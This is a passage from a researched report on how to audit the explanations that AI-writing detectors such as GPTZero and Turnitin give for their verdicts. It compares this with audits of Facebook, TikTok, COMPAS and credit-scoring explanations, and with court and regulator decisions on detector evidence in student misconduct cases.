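The results are poor partly because most of the listed phrases are rare. Only 98 of the 245 terms occurred in the 3,000 essays. "Provided valuable insights" is first on GPTZero's November 2024 list, with a ratio of 902, but it occurred only four times. "Fostering" was last on the October list, with a ratio of 9, but it occurred 249 times. Ranking phrases by ratio favours those that seem to be strong signs of AI writing but rarely occur. The later lists have more of these phrases, which probably explains why the October list reached 0.703 on ChatGPT's essays and the January list only 0.544.

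The ratios also look unreliable. The corrected November list includes "provides valuable insights" twice, once with a ratio of 464 and once with 86. The October list gives a ratio of 155 for "crucial role in shaping", which is close to the phrase in the student's report. Schmalz and Tack compared ChatGPT's essays with the students' essays and got about 10.5 for the same phrase. Their ratio may be lower because students use such phrases more than other people do, but the essays contained too few examples to measure it precisely.

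The test was somewhat unfair to GPTZero because the essays came from older versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The classifiers that used every word also had far more to learn from. But the results are good evidence that a teacher shouldn't treat a few listed phrases as a second detector.

Schmalz and Tack never submitted an essay to GPTZero's detector, so these results are not evidence about the detector itself. If it is anywhere near as accurate on these essays as on GPTZero's own benchmarks, it must use much more than the listed phrases. But "crucial role in shaping" could still strongly affect its verdict on the few essays that contain the phrase. A list can therefore include the phrase that decided one verdict even if it is poor at identifying AI essays in general.

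### Fixing the version and measuring the noise

Neither study edited a text to see how its score changed. A university or an independent auditor could do this with the access customers already have. Since the purpose would be to test the explanation, they should edit test documents whose authorship they know, not work that students are about to submit.

The auditor needs to record the detector's version and the date, because detectors change often. Adam and Cui, in *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, count 15 releases of GPTZero's model in 2025, or about one every three and a half weeks. They criticize academic papers for treating detectors as if they never changed, and mention one that used the version "2025-01-09-base" without saying so in the text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* gives a date for both the GPTZero and Pangram systems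 it used, but writes it as 03.01.2026, which could mean 3 January or 1 March.

A detector can also change in the middle of an investigation. *AI Detection*, a notice to staff at the University of Illinois Springfield from the Center for Online Learning, Research, and Service, includes a warning from Copyleaks that results might differ before and after an upgrade from version 8.1 to version 9 on 8 July. The University of Kentucky tells its instructors that detectors' effectiveness often changes in much less than a semester.

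An auditor can check for unannounced changes to the detector by submitting the same ten unedited documents at the start, middle and end of the experiment. If their scores shift, the detector has probably changed, and the results from before and after shouldn't be averaged together. The auditor can also submit the versions of each document in random order, so that a change doesn't affect only one kind of edit.

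Submitting the same text repeatedly on the same day shows how much the score varies by itself. If a score typically moves by 0.01 between runs, the difference between two scores typically moves by about 0.014 (0.01 times the square root of 2), so a drop of that size means nothing. Some detectors will return the same score every time. For those, the auditor should also make a few trivial edits, such as replacing one place name with another, to measure how much the score changes when the edits shouldn't matter.

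Getting access may be the hardest part. Adam and Cui write that Turnitin restricts its detector to educators and that Copyleaks blocked GPTZero's account, saying GPTZero's evaluations broke the terms of service. They work for a competitor, but a university should still check its own contract before it starts testing. The student in the example would probably have no access to the detector.

### Deciding in advance what the explanation implies

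Before editing the text, the auditor should write down what results to expect if the explanation is faithful. Otherwise almost any result can seem to support it. If deleting a highlighted sentence lowers the score, the auditor can conclude that the highlight was right, and if the score doesn't fall, the auditor can assume that other sentences kept it up.

For a tool like GPTZero's Deep Scan, deleting the sentences it marks as important should lower the AI score more than deleting others. A phrase list gives no such prediction, because the claim behind it is only that AI uses the phrases more often. No deletion test could refute that claim, which is a good reason not to present the list as the cause of a verdict.

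When a detector's score is the share of the text it highlights, a deletion test can succeed by arithmetic alone. Suppose Turnitin highlights 12 of 30 sentences, for a score of 40%. Deleting four highlighted sentences leaves 8 of 26 highlighted, or 31%, while deleting four unhighlighted ones leaves 12 of 26, or 46%. This 15-point gap appears even if the detector judges every remaining sentence as before, so the auditor has to check whether the labels on those sentences change.

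The share of AI text that a detector reports can also be tested with documents whose composition is known. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports that Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University submitted 81 such essays to Turnitin. Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human ones. Its figure was often too high where AI had written 15% to 40% of the words, and consistently too low where AI had written 70% to 100%. Turnitin replied that the scores at least moved in the right direction, and that a small set of artificially mixed essays might not represent real submissions. Both points are fair, but a score of "30%" can still be far from the share that AI wrote.

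### Deleting highlighted and random sentences

For each document, the auditor deletes the highlighted sentences from one copy and records the drop in the score. She then deletes the same number of randomly chosen unhighlighted sentences, with about the same total length, from another copy and records that drop too. Repeating the random deletion ten or twenty times and averaging the drops is better, because a single random choice may include an important sentence. Adam and colleagues reported no such comparison when they tested Deep Scan.

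The random sentences should also come from similar positions. Because GPTZero's windows don't overlap, deleting a sentence shifts the text in every later window, so a deletion near the beginning of a long document changes more windows than one near the end. Documents short enough to fit in one window avoid this problem.

Because of GPTZero's remapping step, a small change inside the network might switch a low-confidence prediction to "human" and produce a large jump in the displayed score. A few such jumps could account for most of an average change in score, so the auditor should look at each document's result as well as the mean.

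Suppose she tests 40 documents (the figures are invented). Deleting the highlighted sentences lowers the AI score by 0.12 on average, and deleting random ones lowers it by 0.10. For each document, she subtracts the random drop from the highlighted drop. These 40 differences have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is

$$0.02 \pm 2.02 \times \frac{0.10}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 0.02 \pm 0.03$$

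or about −0.01 to 0.05. (The 2.02 comes from the *t* distribution for 40 documents.)

The random deletions show that any deletion of that size would cause nearly all of the 0.12 drop, so the drop alone doesn't support the highlights. The interval includes both zero and 0.05, so the highlighted sentences may matter no more than the others, or somewhat more. The test therefore establishes neither that the highlights are faithful nor that they are useless.

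More documents would narrow the interval. If the true difference is 0.02, the auditor needs about 200 documents for an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero. But even a certain difference of that size would be disappointing, because the highlighted sentences would be only slightly more important than sentences picked blindly.

If the random drop had been 0.02 instead of 0.10, the interval would have been about 0.07 to 0.13, and the highlights would clearly contain information about the detector. But the result would still be an average over 40 documents. The highlights could be excellent for 30 of them and worthless for the other ten, and the student's essay might resemble those ten.

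### Real effects that the test can miss

A small difference may also mean that other sentences have the same effect on the score as the highlighted ones, as with the OR detector's two phrases. Suppose an essay has eight sentences in a typical chatbot style, and the detector flags any text with at least four such sentences. The report highlights four of the eight. Deleting those leaves the other four, so the score doesn't change. Deleting four plain sentences instead doesn't change it either. Both drops are zero, even though the detector responds to every highlighted sentence.

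The auditor can check for this by inserting the four highlighted sentences into a human text that the detector cleared, and four unhighlighted sentences from the essay into another copy of that text. In this example, only the copy with the highlighted sentences would get an AI verdict. Both copies will read strangely, so the comparison matters more than either score alone.

Scores close to 1 can hide an effect too. Many classifiers add up evidence on a scale of log-odds, where a score of *p* corresponds to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and then convert the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that deleting the highlighted sentences lowers the log-odds by 3, while deleting random ones lowers them by 1:

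| | Essay that starts at 0.999 | Essay that starts at 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted sentences deleted | 0.980 | 0.25 |
| Random sentences deleted | 0.997 | 0.71 |

The highlighted sentences are three times as important in both essays. In the first essay, the scores differ by less than 0.02, and a report that rounds to the nearest 5% would show both scores as 100%.

*SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, suggests that this ceiling may be common. It describes 18 AI texts from six models, between 65 and 544 words long, and Pangram 3.3.2 scored all of them at 100%. Those verdicts are correct, but in a deletion test on such texts, the score could easily stay at 100% whatever anyone deleted.

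Choosing documents with middling scores would make the test more sensitive, but the sentences that most affect a middling score may not be the ones that most affect a high-confidence verdict. An auditor could report results for the two kinds of document separately. If the detector's interface gives the score to several decimal places, she can also compare log-odds, as long as the vendor hasn't remapped the score.

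### Changing a named feature and comparing similar texts

When an explanation names a feature, the auditor can test it by changing that feature and as little else as possible. To test the phrase "plays a crucial role", for example, she might take 40 human-written texts that the detector cleared and insert the phrase where it fits. In a second copy of each text, she inserts an ordinary phrase of the same length at the same place. If scores rise more with the named phrase than with the ordinary one, the named phrase has some effect. She should repeat the test with several ordinary phrases, because the choice of ordinary phrase can also affect the score.

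The comparison is necessary because any edit may change the score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) examined 135,389 pairs of documents before and after professional editing. The same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. So if an auditor replaces a stock phrase with smoother prose and the score changes, either the missing phrase or the better writing might be the cause. A result for one vendor's detector is also weak evidence about another's.

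Some features are nearly impossible to isolate. Making a passage less predictable means using different words, which also changes its meaning, tone or length. The auditor can try many rewrites and check whether the score tends to follow perplexity, but this would show only a general tendency. She can also find effects by chance. If none of ten GPTZero AI Patterns affects the score and she tests each one separately at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have an effect, assuming the tests are independent.

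Finally, a detector should give similar reasons for similar texts. The auditor can change a detail that ought to be irrelevant, such as the name of a town, and compare the highlights. If the detector highlights four of the 30 sentences in each version and three are the same, that is far more than the average of about 0.5 shared sentences expected from random highlighting. If the versions usually share only one, a teacher shouldn't attach much importance to which four sentences the detector highlighted in the text she checked.

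She can also look for Le Merrer and Trédan's incoherent pairs, here meaning two essays with the same listed phrases but opposite verdicts. Finding such a pair would prove much more than finding consistent explanations, because a phrase list always returns the same phrases for the same text, even if the detector ignores them.

### What queries alone cannot settle

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, argues that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them submit inputs and see the outputs. The main advantage of this access is that the results show how the real system behaves. An auditor who relies on a vendor's documents can't be sure that they describe this behavior accurately, as GPTZero's old help article shows.

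Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, agree that queries are useful but argue that they reveal too little. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave on other inputs. A developer can also tune a system to test cases it has already seen, as Luck and colleagues did, so the auditor should keep her documents private until she has finished.

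An auditor who sees only the final score also can't tell how much each part of the system contributed to a change. If deleting a sentence lowers a GPTZero score from 0.87 to 0.40, the network may have responded strongly to that sentence, or the remapping step may have magnified a small response. She also can't tell whether the network reacted to the missing sentence or to the awkward gap it left, although the random deletions help with this.

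Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. Applied to a detector, they would allow roughly the following:

| Access | What the auditor can use | What she could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submitted texts and displayed results | Whether a particular edit changes the verdict |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as window scores or the score before remapping | Which stage of the calculation produced the change |
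| White-box | Weights, internal activity and gradients, with the ability to retrain | Whether the verdict uses a feature that the network encodes |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the vendor's own tests | Where a shortcut came from, and how the vendor made the highlights or phrase list |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three kinds of access, so a vendor could provide training records without giving anyone the weights. It might be all an auditor needs to check a phrase list, because the code would show whether the phrases enter the calculation of the score at least as directly as any experiment on the network could.

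Because NotAI.AI is an open detector, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues could check that the contributions in its explanations added up to the classifier's score on the log-odds scale, with an average error of about three millionths. Nobody outside GPTZero can do the same for Deep Scan. But this check only confirms the arithmetic. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP contributions can add up exactly and still mislead someone about what would happen if the text changed.

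White-box access doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. Bastings and colleagues had access to every weight in their networks, yet some of the gradient methods they tried missed more than half of the planted words. Casper and colleagues are right that fuller access allows much stronger tests, but it helps only if someone runs those tests.

Vendors have good reason to protect their weights, since a leak would help competitors and anyone trying to evade detection. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce the risk. A vendor could let auditors run their own analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, an arrangement they call de facto white-box access. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the detector and send them to the vendor to run on the real one. They could also work at the vendor's offices under confidentiality agreements, much as financial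 auditors and nuclear inspectors do.

The student would need less than that. The vendor may have replaced the detector that scored her essay in September before a hearing in November, and tests of the new version could give a different answer. If the vendor kept the old version and let an auditor query it and see the scores before remapping, she could have the essay rescored without the four highlighted sentences to find out whether the verdict depended on them.

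## Audits of explanations given by other closed systems

Facebook tells users why they are seeing an ad, and TikTok tells them why it recommended a video. Northpointe, which developed a criminal-risk score called COMPAS, published an equation for a calculation that it otherwise keeps secret. Researchers have tested all three explanations and found each one wrong or misleading in some way. They couldn't look inside the systems, so each team needed another way to find the true explanation.

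### Facebook's reasons for showing an ad

Facebook introduced its ad explanations in 2014. A few years later, clicking "Why am I seeing this?" usually produced two statements. The first gave a definite reason, such as the advertiser wanting to reach people interested in electronic music. The second began "There may be other reasons" and mentioned age, gender and location.

In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) bought Facebook ads themselves so that they could compare Facebook's explanations of why users saw the ads with the actual targeting. Advertisers on Facebook define an audience by choosing attributes, such as an interest in photography. The team placed ads for holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice, recorded which attributes they had chosen, and collected the explanations through a browser extension that 35 volunteers had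 installed.

Getting the ads to the volunteers was the hard part. The team added the volunteers to lists of people taken from public voter records or phone numbers, targeted attributes the volunteers were known to have, and usually bid €25 per thousand views when Facebook suggested €7 to €8. Of 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, and the team collected 254 explanations from 14 people.

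In 79 campaigns, the ads targeted only people who had all of two or three chosen attributes. Facebook never listed more than one of them in its explanation. When the attributes were of the same type, such as two interests, it always listed the most common one. A volunteer targeted for an interest in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) would see only video games listed. When the types differed, Facebook gave demographic attributes priority over interests, and behaviour the lowest priority.

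These ads worked like the AND detector, because a volunteer who lacked any one of the attributes would not have been in the audience. The listed attribute was therefore a real reason, but it narrowed the audience the least. Andreou and colleagues warn that an advertiser could use this to hide a sensitive attribute by adding a very common one, such as using Facebook on a mobile device, which applied to two billion people.

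Facebook also gave reasons that didn't exist. In 65 campaigns the team chose no location, yet Facebook said in every explanation that the advertiser may want to reach people living where the volunteer was. Andreou and colleagues call these explanations misleading rather than incorrect because of the word "may". They suspect that the software filled in the user's current location by default, and don't believe Facebook meant to mislead anyone.

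A single counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that explanations are complete, even in a sample as small as fourteen people. The study couldn't have shown that Facebook's explanations are always right, however many volunteers it had.

Even a full list of attributes would have explained only the advertiser's choices, not why a user saw this ad instead of another. Facebook also infers which attributes she has and runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach her.

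Facebook replied in Quartz that people in its own tests preferred a few reasons to a detailed list, and that it was working on the location problem. It defended the word "may" on the grounds that its algorithm might have shown the ad for other reasons. Goga, one of the researchers, acknowledged in The Conversation that Facebook doesn't claim to give complete explanations. But a preference for short explanations doesn't justify picking the most common attribute, since the rarest would be just as short and more informative.

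### When the advertiser no longer chooses

Facebook soon stopped letting advertisers target people using attributes from data brokers. Its explanations for these ads had named the broker but not the attribute. Its parent company, Meta, made a bigger change in 2022, when it introduced software that finds an audience for the advertiser. The software uses data such as past purchases and browsing, so the advertiser might not specify any interests.

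Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, examined how this affected the explanations by collecting ads and explanations from 201 Facebook users in early 2024. Most explanations of ads with obviously local content mentioned no local targeting, even though location seemed to matter. In 2018, by contrast, Facebook had named locations that no advertiser chose.

This evidence is weaker than the 2018 evidence because other people had placed the ads, so the researchers didn't know the true targeting. A restaurant might have asked for adults anywhere in the country and left Meta's software to find the ones nearby. The explanation would then correctly report the restaurant's choice, but that choice would say little about why a particular person saw the ad. GPTZero's old help article went out of date in a similar way.

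In 2023 Meta added a section about the user's own activity to its ad explanations. According to Castleman and Korolova, the activities listed there come from machine learning models "similar to" those involved in delivering the ads. Because they may not be the same models, this section could have the problems of a surrogate model.

The study also tested whether users could act on what they learned. Meta presents the explanations as a guide to its ad controls, which include a "See less" button for topics such as parenting and body weight control. The researchers asked a random half of the participants to use the button. Using it did not significantly reduce the number of ads on those topics, and users couldn't tell from the explanations why the ads kept coming.

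### TikTok's reasons for recommending a video

TikTok began rolling out explanations of its video recommendations on 20 December 2022. Users tap a question mark to see reasons such as their previous interactions, according to Dazed. TikTok presented the feature as a way to help people understand why they got a particular video, in an announcement quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*.

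Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated accounts to test the reasons TikTok gives for recommending videos. They controlled everything the accounts did, so they could compare each reason with the account's actual history. One account had never commented on anything, but TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account.

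The stated reason is false however the recommendation algorithm works, so this test can be run without knowing the algorithm. It doesn't show why the error happened. A badly designed message template could produce it as easily as an intention to mislead.

The test can catch only reasons that contradict the account's history. Suppose an account has watched fifty cooking videos and TikTok recommends another with the explanation "you watched similar videos". The statement is true, but TikTok might have recommended the video just because it was popular. To find out, researchers would need to check how often a second account that hadn't watched any cooking videos got the same recommendation.

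Mousavi and colleagues also found that TikTok's explanations always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country. A reason given for every recommendation can't explain why TikTok chose one popular video over another.

The 34% figure may not describe TikTok today. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier audits of the platform's recommendations and found that they were hard to reproduce and their findings were soon out of date. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) uses automated accounts on the mobile app to test user controls such as the "Not interested" button. Users had complained that the button didn't stop similar videos from appearing.

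### COMPAS and the defendant's age

COMPAS rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, on a scale from 1 to 10. Northpointe, which now also uses the name equivant, calculates a raw score first and then converts it to this scale. Its guide for practitioners gives an equation for the raw score for violent crime, which in standard notation is

$$\text{score} = -w_1 A - w_2 F + w_3 V + w_4 E + w_5 N$$

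Here *A* is the defendant's age and *F* is the age at first arrest. *V*, *E* and *N* are ratings, based on a questionnaire and criminal records, for history of violence, problems with work and education, and noncompliance (such as offending while on probation). The guide doesn't disclose the weights *w*.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, found a way to test the equation without knowing the weights. For people whose first arrest was at their current age and who have the lowest possible ratings on everything else, *F* equals *A*, so their score changes with age at a constant rate of −(*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>) per year. Nobody of the same age can score lower, so if the equation is right, a plot of everyone's score against age should have a straight lower edge.

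The team made this plot for defendants in Broward County, Florida, using records that the news organisation ProPublica had published. The lower edge was curved. They approximated it with four straight segments:

| Age | Change in the violence score per year of age |
|---|---|
| Up to 21.77 | −0.205 |
| 21.77 to 34.51 | −0.070 |
| 34.51 to 47.91 | −0.040 |
| Over 47.91 | −0.026 |

An extra year of age lowers the score about eight times as much at 20 as at 50, but the published equation implies the same reduction at every age.

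The method assumes that the data include someone with the lowest ratings at almost every age. The team could check this for most of the criminal-history questions, but had no answers to the 12 questions about work and education. If hardly any 19-year-olds had the lowest rating for work, the edge would be too high at 19 and might look curved even if the equation were right. Rudin and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the lowest-risk answers to such questions should be fairly common.

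Northpointe's reply makes the curve more credible. Its representatives, Jackson and Mendoza, wrote that the guide was not a technical document, that its description of the score was "clearly informal", and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker took this to mean that COMPAS may indeed transform age before using it, and asked how anyone was supposed to recognise an equation as informal. Northpointe has a point that practitioners don't need every technical detail, but a sentence explaining that the equation was simplified would have avoided the problem.

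Jackson and Mendoza added that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring logic. Defendants don't have that access, as Rudin and colleagues replied.

The researchers had also found that COMPAS scores seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history, but they had counted charges, and Northpointe replied that COMPAS counts arrests. When they redid the analysis with arrests, they began to see a clearer pattern for the general score. An outsider who measures an input differently from the system can easily conclude that the system ignores it.

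The number of inputs also caused confusion, with researchers often describing COMPAS as using 137 variables. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to another study, equivant objected that most of these measure a defendant's needs and are not used to predict risk. Rudin and colleagues later agreed that the violence score uses at most 26 of the questionnaire's items.

### What a wrong account of age did to the debate on race

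The shape of the age effect matters for ProPublica's disputed conclusion that Black defendants got higher COMPAS scores than white ones even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. To allow for age, ProPublica sorted defendants into three broad bands. If scores fall steeply in the early twenties, people in the same band can have very different scores because of age alone. Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger, so some of the effect of age could have looked like an effect of race.

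Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from COMPAS scores and tried to predict the remainder. For the violence score, including race reduced the typical error of their linear model only from 0.472 to 0.464. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This is a reasonable objection to ProPublica's analysis, but it doesn't prove that COMPAS makes no use of race or things closely related to it. Like the surrogate models of GPTZero's verdicts, these models show what predicts the score but not what the software uses to calculate it.

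A general description of the formula also doesn't help much with an individual score. A 2018 draft of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* by Rudin, Wang and Coker describes Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was refused parole after an error on his COMPAS form. He noticed the error later but couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. Northpointe could have settled the question by correcting that answer and running the software again.

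By March 2020 Northpointe was trying to make its COMPAS model public under a patent, which Rudin and colleagues welcomed as a big change. COMPAS remains in use, and a 2026 report by the UNM Institute for Social Research reassessed it at a New Mexico jail. The report covers the accuracy and reliability of COMPAS's predictions, not the company's description of the model.

### Tools that explain credit decisions

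US lenders have to give reasons when they refuse somebody credit, so a lender that uses machine learning needs a way to get reasons out of its model. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, tested tools for this from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI), along with several open-source ones. Blattner and Spiess carried out the empirical work with FinRegLab and reported it in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023).

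The researchers used a range of lending models built for the study, so they didn't need to audit any lender's secret system. They checked, among other things, whether different tools gave consistent answers to the same question about the same model. This check is useful because the reasons an applicant receives shouldn't depend on which company sold her bank its software.

Agreement between the tools doesn't show that they are right, but researchers with access to the model can test the explanations more directly. Suppose a lending model approves applicants who score at least 0.50 and refuses a woman who scores 0.40 (the numbers are invented). One tool attributes the refusal to her credit card balance and another to her late payments. The researchers can lower the balance and run the model again, then restore it and remove the late payments. If the first change raises her score to 0.53 and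 the second only to 0.44, the lower balance would have got her the loan, but removing the late payments alone wouldn't have.

The tools also have more than one use. A shorter paper from the same project, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, describes transparency in lending as mainly a means to other ends, including preventing discrimination and helping consumers. It reports that automated tools can improve fairness by searching for alternative models that discriminate less. This helps a lender choose a model, but it doesn't show a refused applicant whether the reasons in her letter were correct.

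The models were built for the study, so its results apply to the tools and not to the letters real applicants received. A bank might use a good tool with poor settings, or lose information when it turns the tool's numbers into a sentence.

### What a detector's customer could copy

Each test relied on something that the researchers knew or controlled. A school that buys a detector has some of these advantages:

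| Audit | What made the test possible | Does a detector's customer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | The researchers chose the targeting themselves | No, only the vendor can train the detector |
| TikTok | The researchers controlled everything the accounts did | Yes, the customer can write or edit the whole text |
| COMPAS | The company published a precise equation, and many defendants' scores were public | Partly, because vendors publish a few precise claims |
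| Credit tools | The researchers had the models | No |

A detector is easier to test than TikTok in one respect, because its score should depend mainly on the submitted text and the software version. A TikTok recommendation can depend on what thousands of other people are watching that day.

The TikTok test would work better on tools that describe a text instead of quoting it, such as GPTZero's AI Patterns, than on phrase lists. A teacher could submit a text with no groups of three and see whether the tool still reports "Everything in Threes". A simple copy of the test wouldn't work on a phrase list. If the report lists "plays a crucial role", that phrase is in the essay, so the list can't make the kind of mistake TikTok made about comments.

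*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), a study of the page where Google shows users what it has inferred about them, proposes a test that suits detectors well. It defines a transparency tool as opaque if something a user does has a significant effect on the ads she sees but no effect on what the tool shows her. The equivalent for a detector would be one of Le Merrer and Trédan's incoherent pairs, where the verdict changes but the listed phrases don't. The study points out that a tool can pass this test without being fully transparent. The tool might show one interest while the ads depend on another that usually accompanies it.

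The COMPAS method is harder to apply to AI detectors. It worked because the COMPAS score had a short list of inputs, each of which was supposed to move the score in a known direction. No vendor has published such a list for a neural detector, and one may not exist. But some of the vendors' claims are precise enough to test. For example, a teacher can count the highlighted sentences in a Turnitin report and check whether they match the percentage.

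GPTZero's claim that its detector masks headings is better suited to testing, because it concerns how the score is calculated. A customer can replace a heading that the report shows in gray with a very different one of the same length. If the masking works, the score shouldn't change by more than it does when she submits the same text twice. One clear, repeatable change would show that the masking had failed for that text.

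The Facebook test gave the most direct evidence, because the researchers knew the true targeting for every ad they placed. Customers can't do the same with a commercial detector, but a vendor could train a copy of its detector on texts in which a made-up word decides the label, as Bastings and colleagues did with their classifiers, and then run its explanation tool on the copy. If a tool like Deep Scan didn't highlight the sentences containing the word, the test would show that the tool can miss the real reason for a verdict. A school could ask for the results before renewing its contract, and the vendor could share them without revealing its weights.

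## Disputes, regulators and courts

When a student reaches a misconduct hearing, nobody will have tested the detector's highlights for her. She has to answer the report, and the people judging her usually know no more about the detector than she does. Judges and ombudsmen who review such hearings tend to ask whether the university treated the student fairly. Courts and regulators outside education have said more about what evidence a vendor needs to support its claims and what someone can demand to know about an automated decision.

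### The Adelphi case

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, submitted a history essay at Adelphi University in New York. A tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with it. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%, and his professor gave it a zero and reported him. The university's academic integrity officer found him responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. His parents ran the essay through the Grammarly and ZeroGPT detectors and reported a 0% chance that AI had written it.

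Newby sued in the state's trial court, which New York calls the Supreme Court. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. When New York courts review a private university's disciplinary decision, they consider only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow its own rules, and Marber found that Adelphi had done both.

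Marber relied mainly on an email that the professor sent Newby the day after the finding. The professor had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and he advised Newby to remind the officer that AI had not written the essay. Marber held that this undermined the accusation. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser and ignored the results from the other two detectors, and the officer who made the finding had also decided the appeal.

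The judgment records Turnitin's score but doesn't record anyone explaining it. The highlights could hardly have helped, because at a score of 100% they cover every sentence that Turnitin evaluated. Marber held only that the officer should have considered all the results, and she didn't decide which detector was right.

The judgment in Orion Newby's lawsuit against Adelphi contains no finding that he had not used AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported one. His win is still notable because US courts have historically been reluctant to overturn schools' decisions on academic integrity, as Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) points out. But if the professor had stood by his accusation and the university had followed its rules, Adelphi might well have won with the same unexplained 100% score.

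### Complaints in England and Wales

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews students' complaints against universities in England and Wales. In July 2025 it published guidance and a set of case summaries, *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). Five of the complaints involved a detector:

| Who complained | Evidence of AI use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic student | Detector report, comparison with the student's other essays | Upheld: the university withheld some of the evidence and gave too few reasons |
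| International student | Turnitin result, then an oral exam | Upheld: the university shared no evidence beforehand and didn't adequately explain its finding |
| Second international student | Turnitin result, then an oral exam | Partly upheld: the university didn't show what evidence led to the AI finding |
| Postgraduate student | Turnitin result, false references | Settled: the university agreed that its decision lacked detail and offered to reconsider |
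| MBA student, about a marker's feedback | Result from a detector that the student used | Not upheld: the university could reasonably give the marker's own account more weight |

The summaries include no explanation, from Turnitin or anyone else, of why the detectors flagged the work. In the second international student's case, the panel relied instead on an admission the student never made. The OIA read the transcript of the oral exam and found that the student had described using Google to look up synonyms, because English was not their first language. The university had reported this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA also criticised the university for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers, but accepted a separate finding that the student had colluded with someone.

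The autistic student had an unusual argument about accuracy, because the same software had flagged one of their earlier essays and the university had agreed that AI hadn't written it. The OIA sent the case back because of the missing evidence and reasons, without deciding whether the software was biased against the student's style. The university then cleared the student.

The same caution about accuracy appears in the MBA student's case, in which the student used a detector to accuse a marker. The university replied that such tools aren't conclusive, and the OIA agreed that they can be unreliable. A university that defends its staff this way will find it awkward to treat a detector's result as conclusive against a student.

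In its *Casework note*, the OIA put the burden of proof on the university. It told universities to share detector reports with students, give clear reasons for their findings, and say which aspect of the work raised suspicion.

These are demands for the university's reasons, not the detector's. A panel could seem to meet them by copying the four highlighted sentences and the three phrases from the student's report into its letter. The letter would look specific even if those sentences had barely affected the score. The false references in the postgraduate's case were a better reason because anyone can check them. That student responded with the correct sources and earlier drafts, and the OIA was concerned that the university hadn't shown why this didn't persuade it.

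In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem (2026) calls on universities to stop using detection as primary evidence until an independent party has validated the tools. That validation would need to cover the tools' explanations as well as their verdicts.

### The order against Workado

In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a final order against Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, which had advertised that its detector was 98% accurate. Workado settled the allegations of misleading advertising without admitting or denying them.

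According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company's detector used a model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and posted online. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, but Workado sold it mainly for marketing copy and told customers it had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia. In the students' own tests on non-academic text, the model was 74.5% accurate at best and identified only 53.2% of the AI texts.

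An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is fair for AI texts but not for human ones. The model got 53.2% of AI texts right and 74.5% of texts overall. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of AI and human texts, it got 95.8% of the human texts right, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5, while a coin toss would have wrongly flagged about half of them.

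The order prohibits Workado from making claims about how effectively its products detect AI content unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests or other evidence from qualified people who worked objectively and used methods that their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must be extensive and recent enough to support the claim. The FTC also requires Workado to keep its test data and a record of why it chose the method and metrics and why it thinks the data resemble what customers will submit. Workado must also keep any studies or complaints it has that contradict a claim.

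Workado's tool also explained its verdicts. It coloured sentences red, orange or green, and pointing at a red one brought up the message "reads very robotic". Workado's advertising said that the detector looked for repetitive words, a lack of natural flow and a generic tone. It even presented some false positives as a selling point, boasting that the detector could flag human writing that sounded robotic. But the students had trained the model only to separate two sets of abstracts. The model might have learned to respond to a generic tone, though the complaint mentions no test of this.

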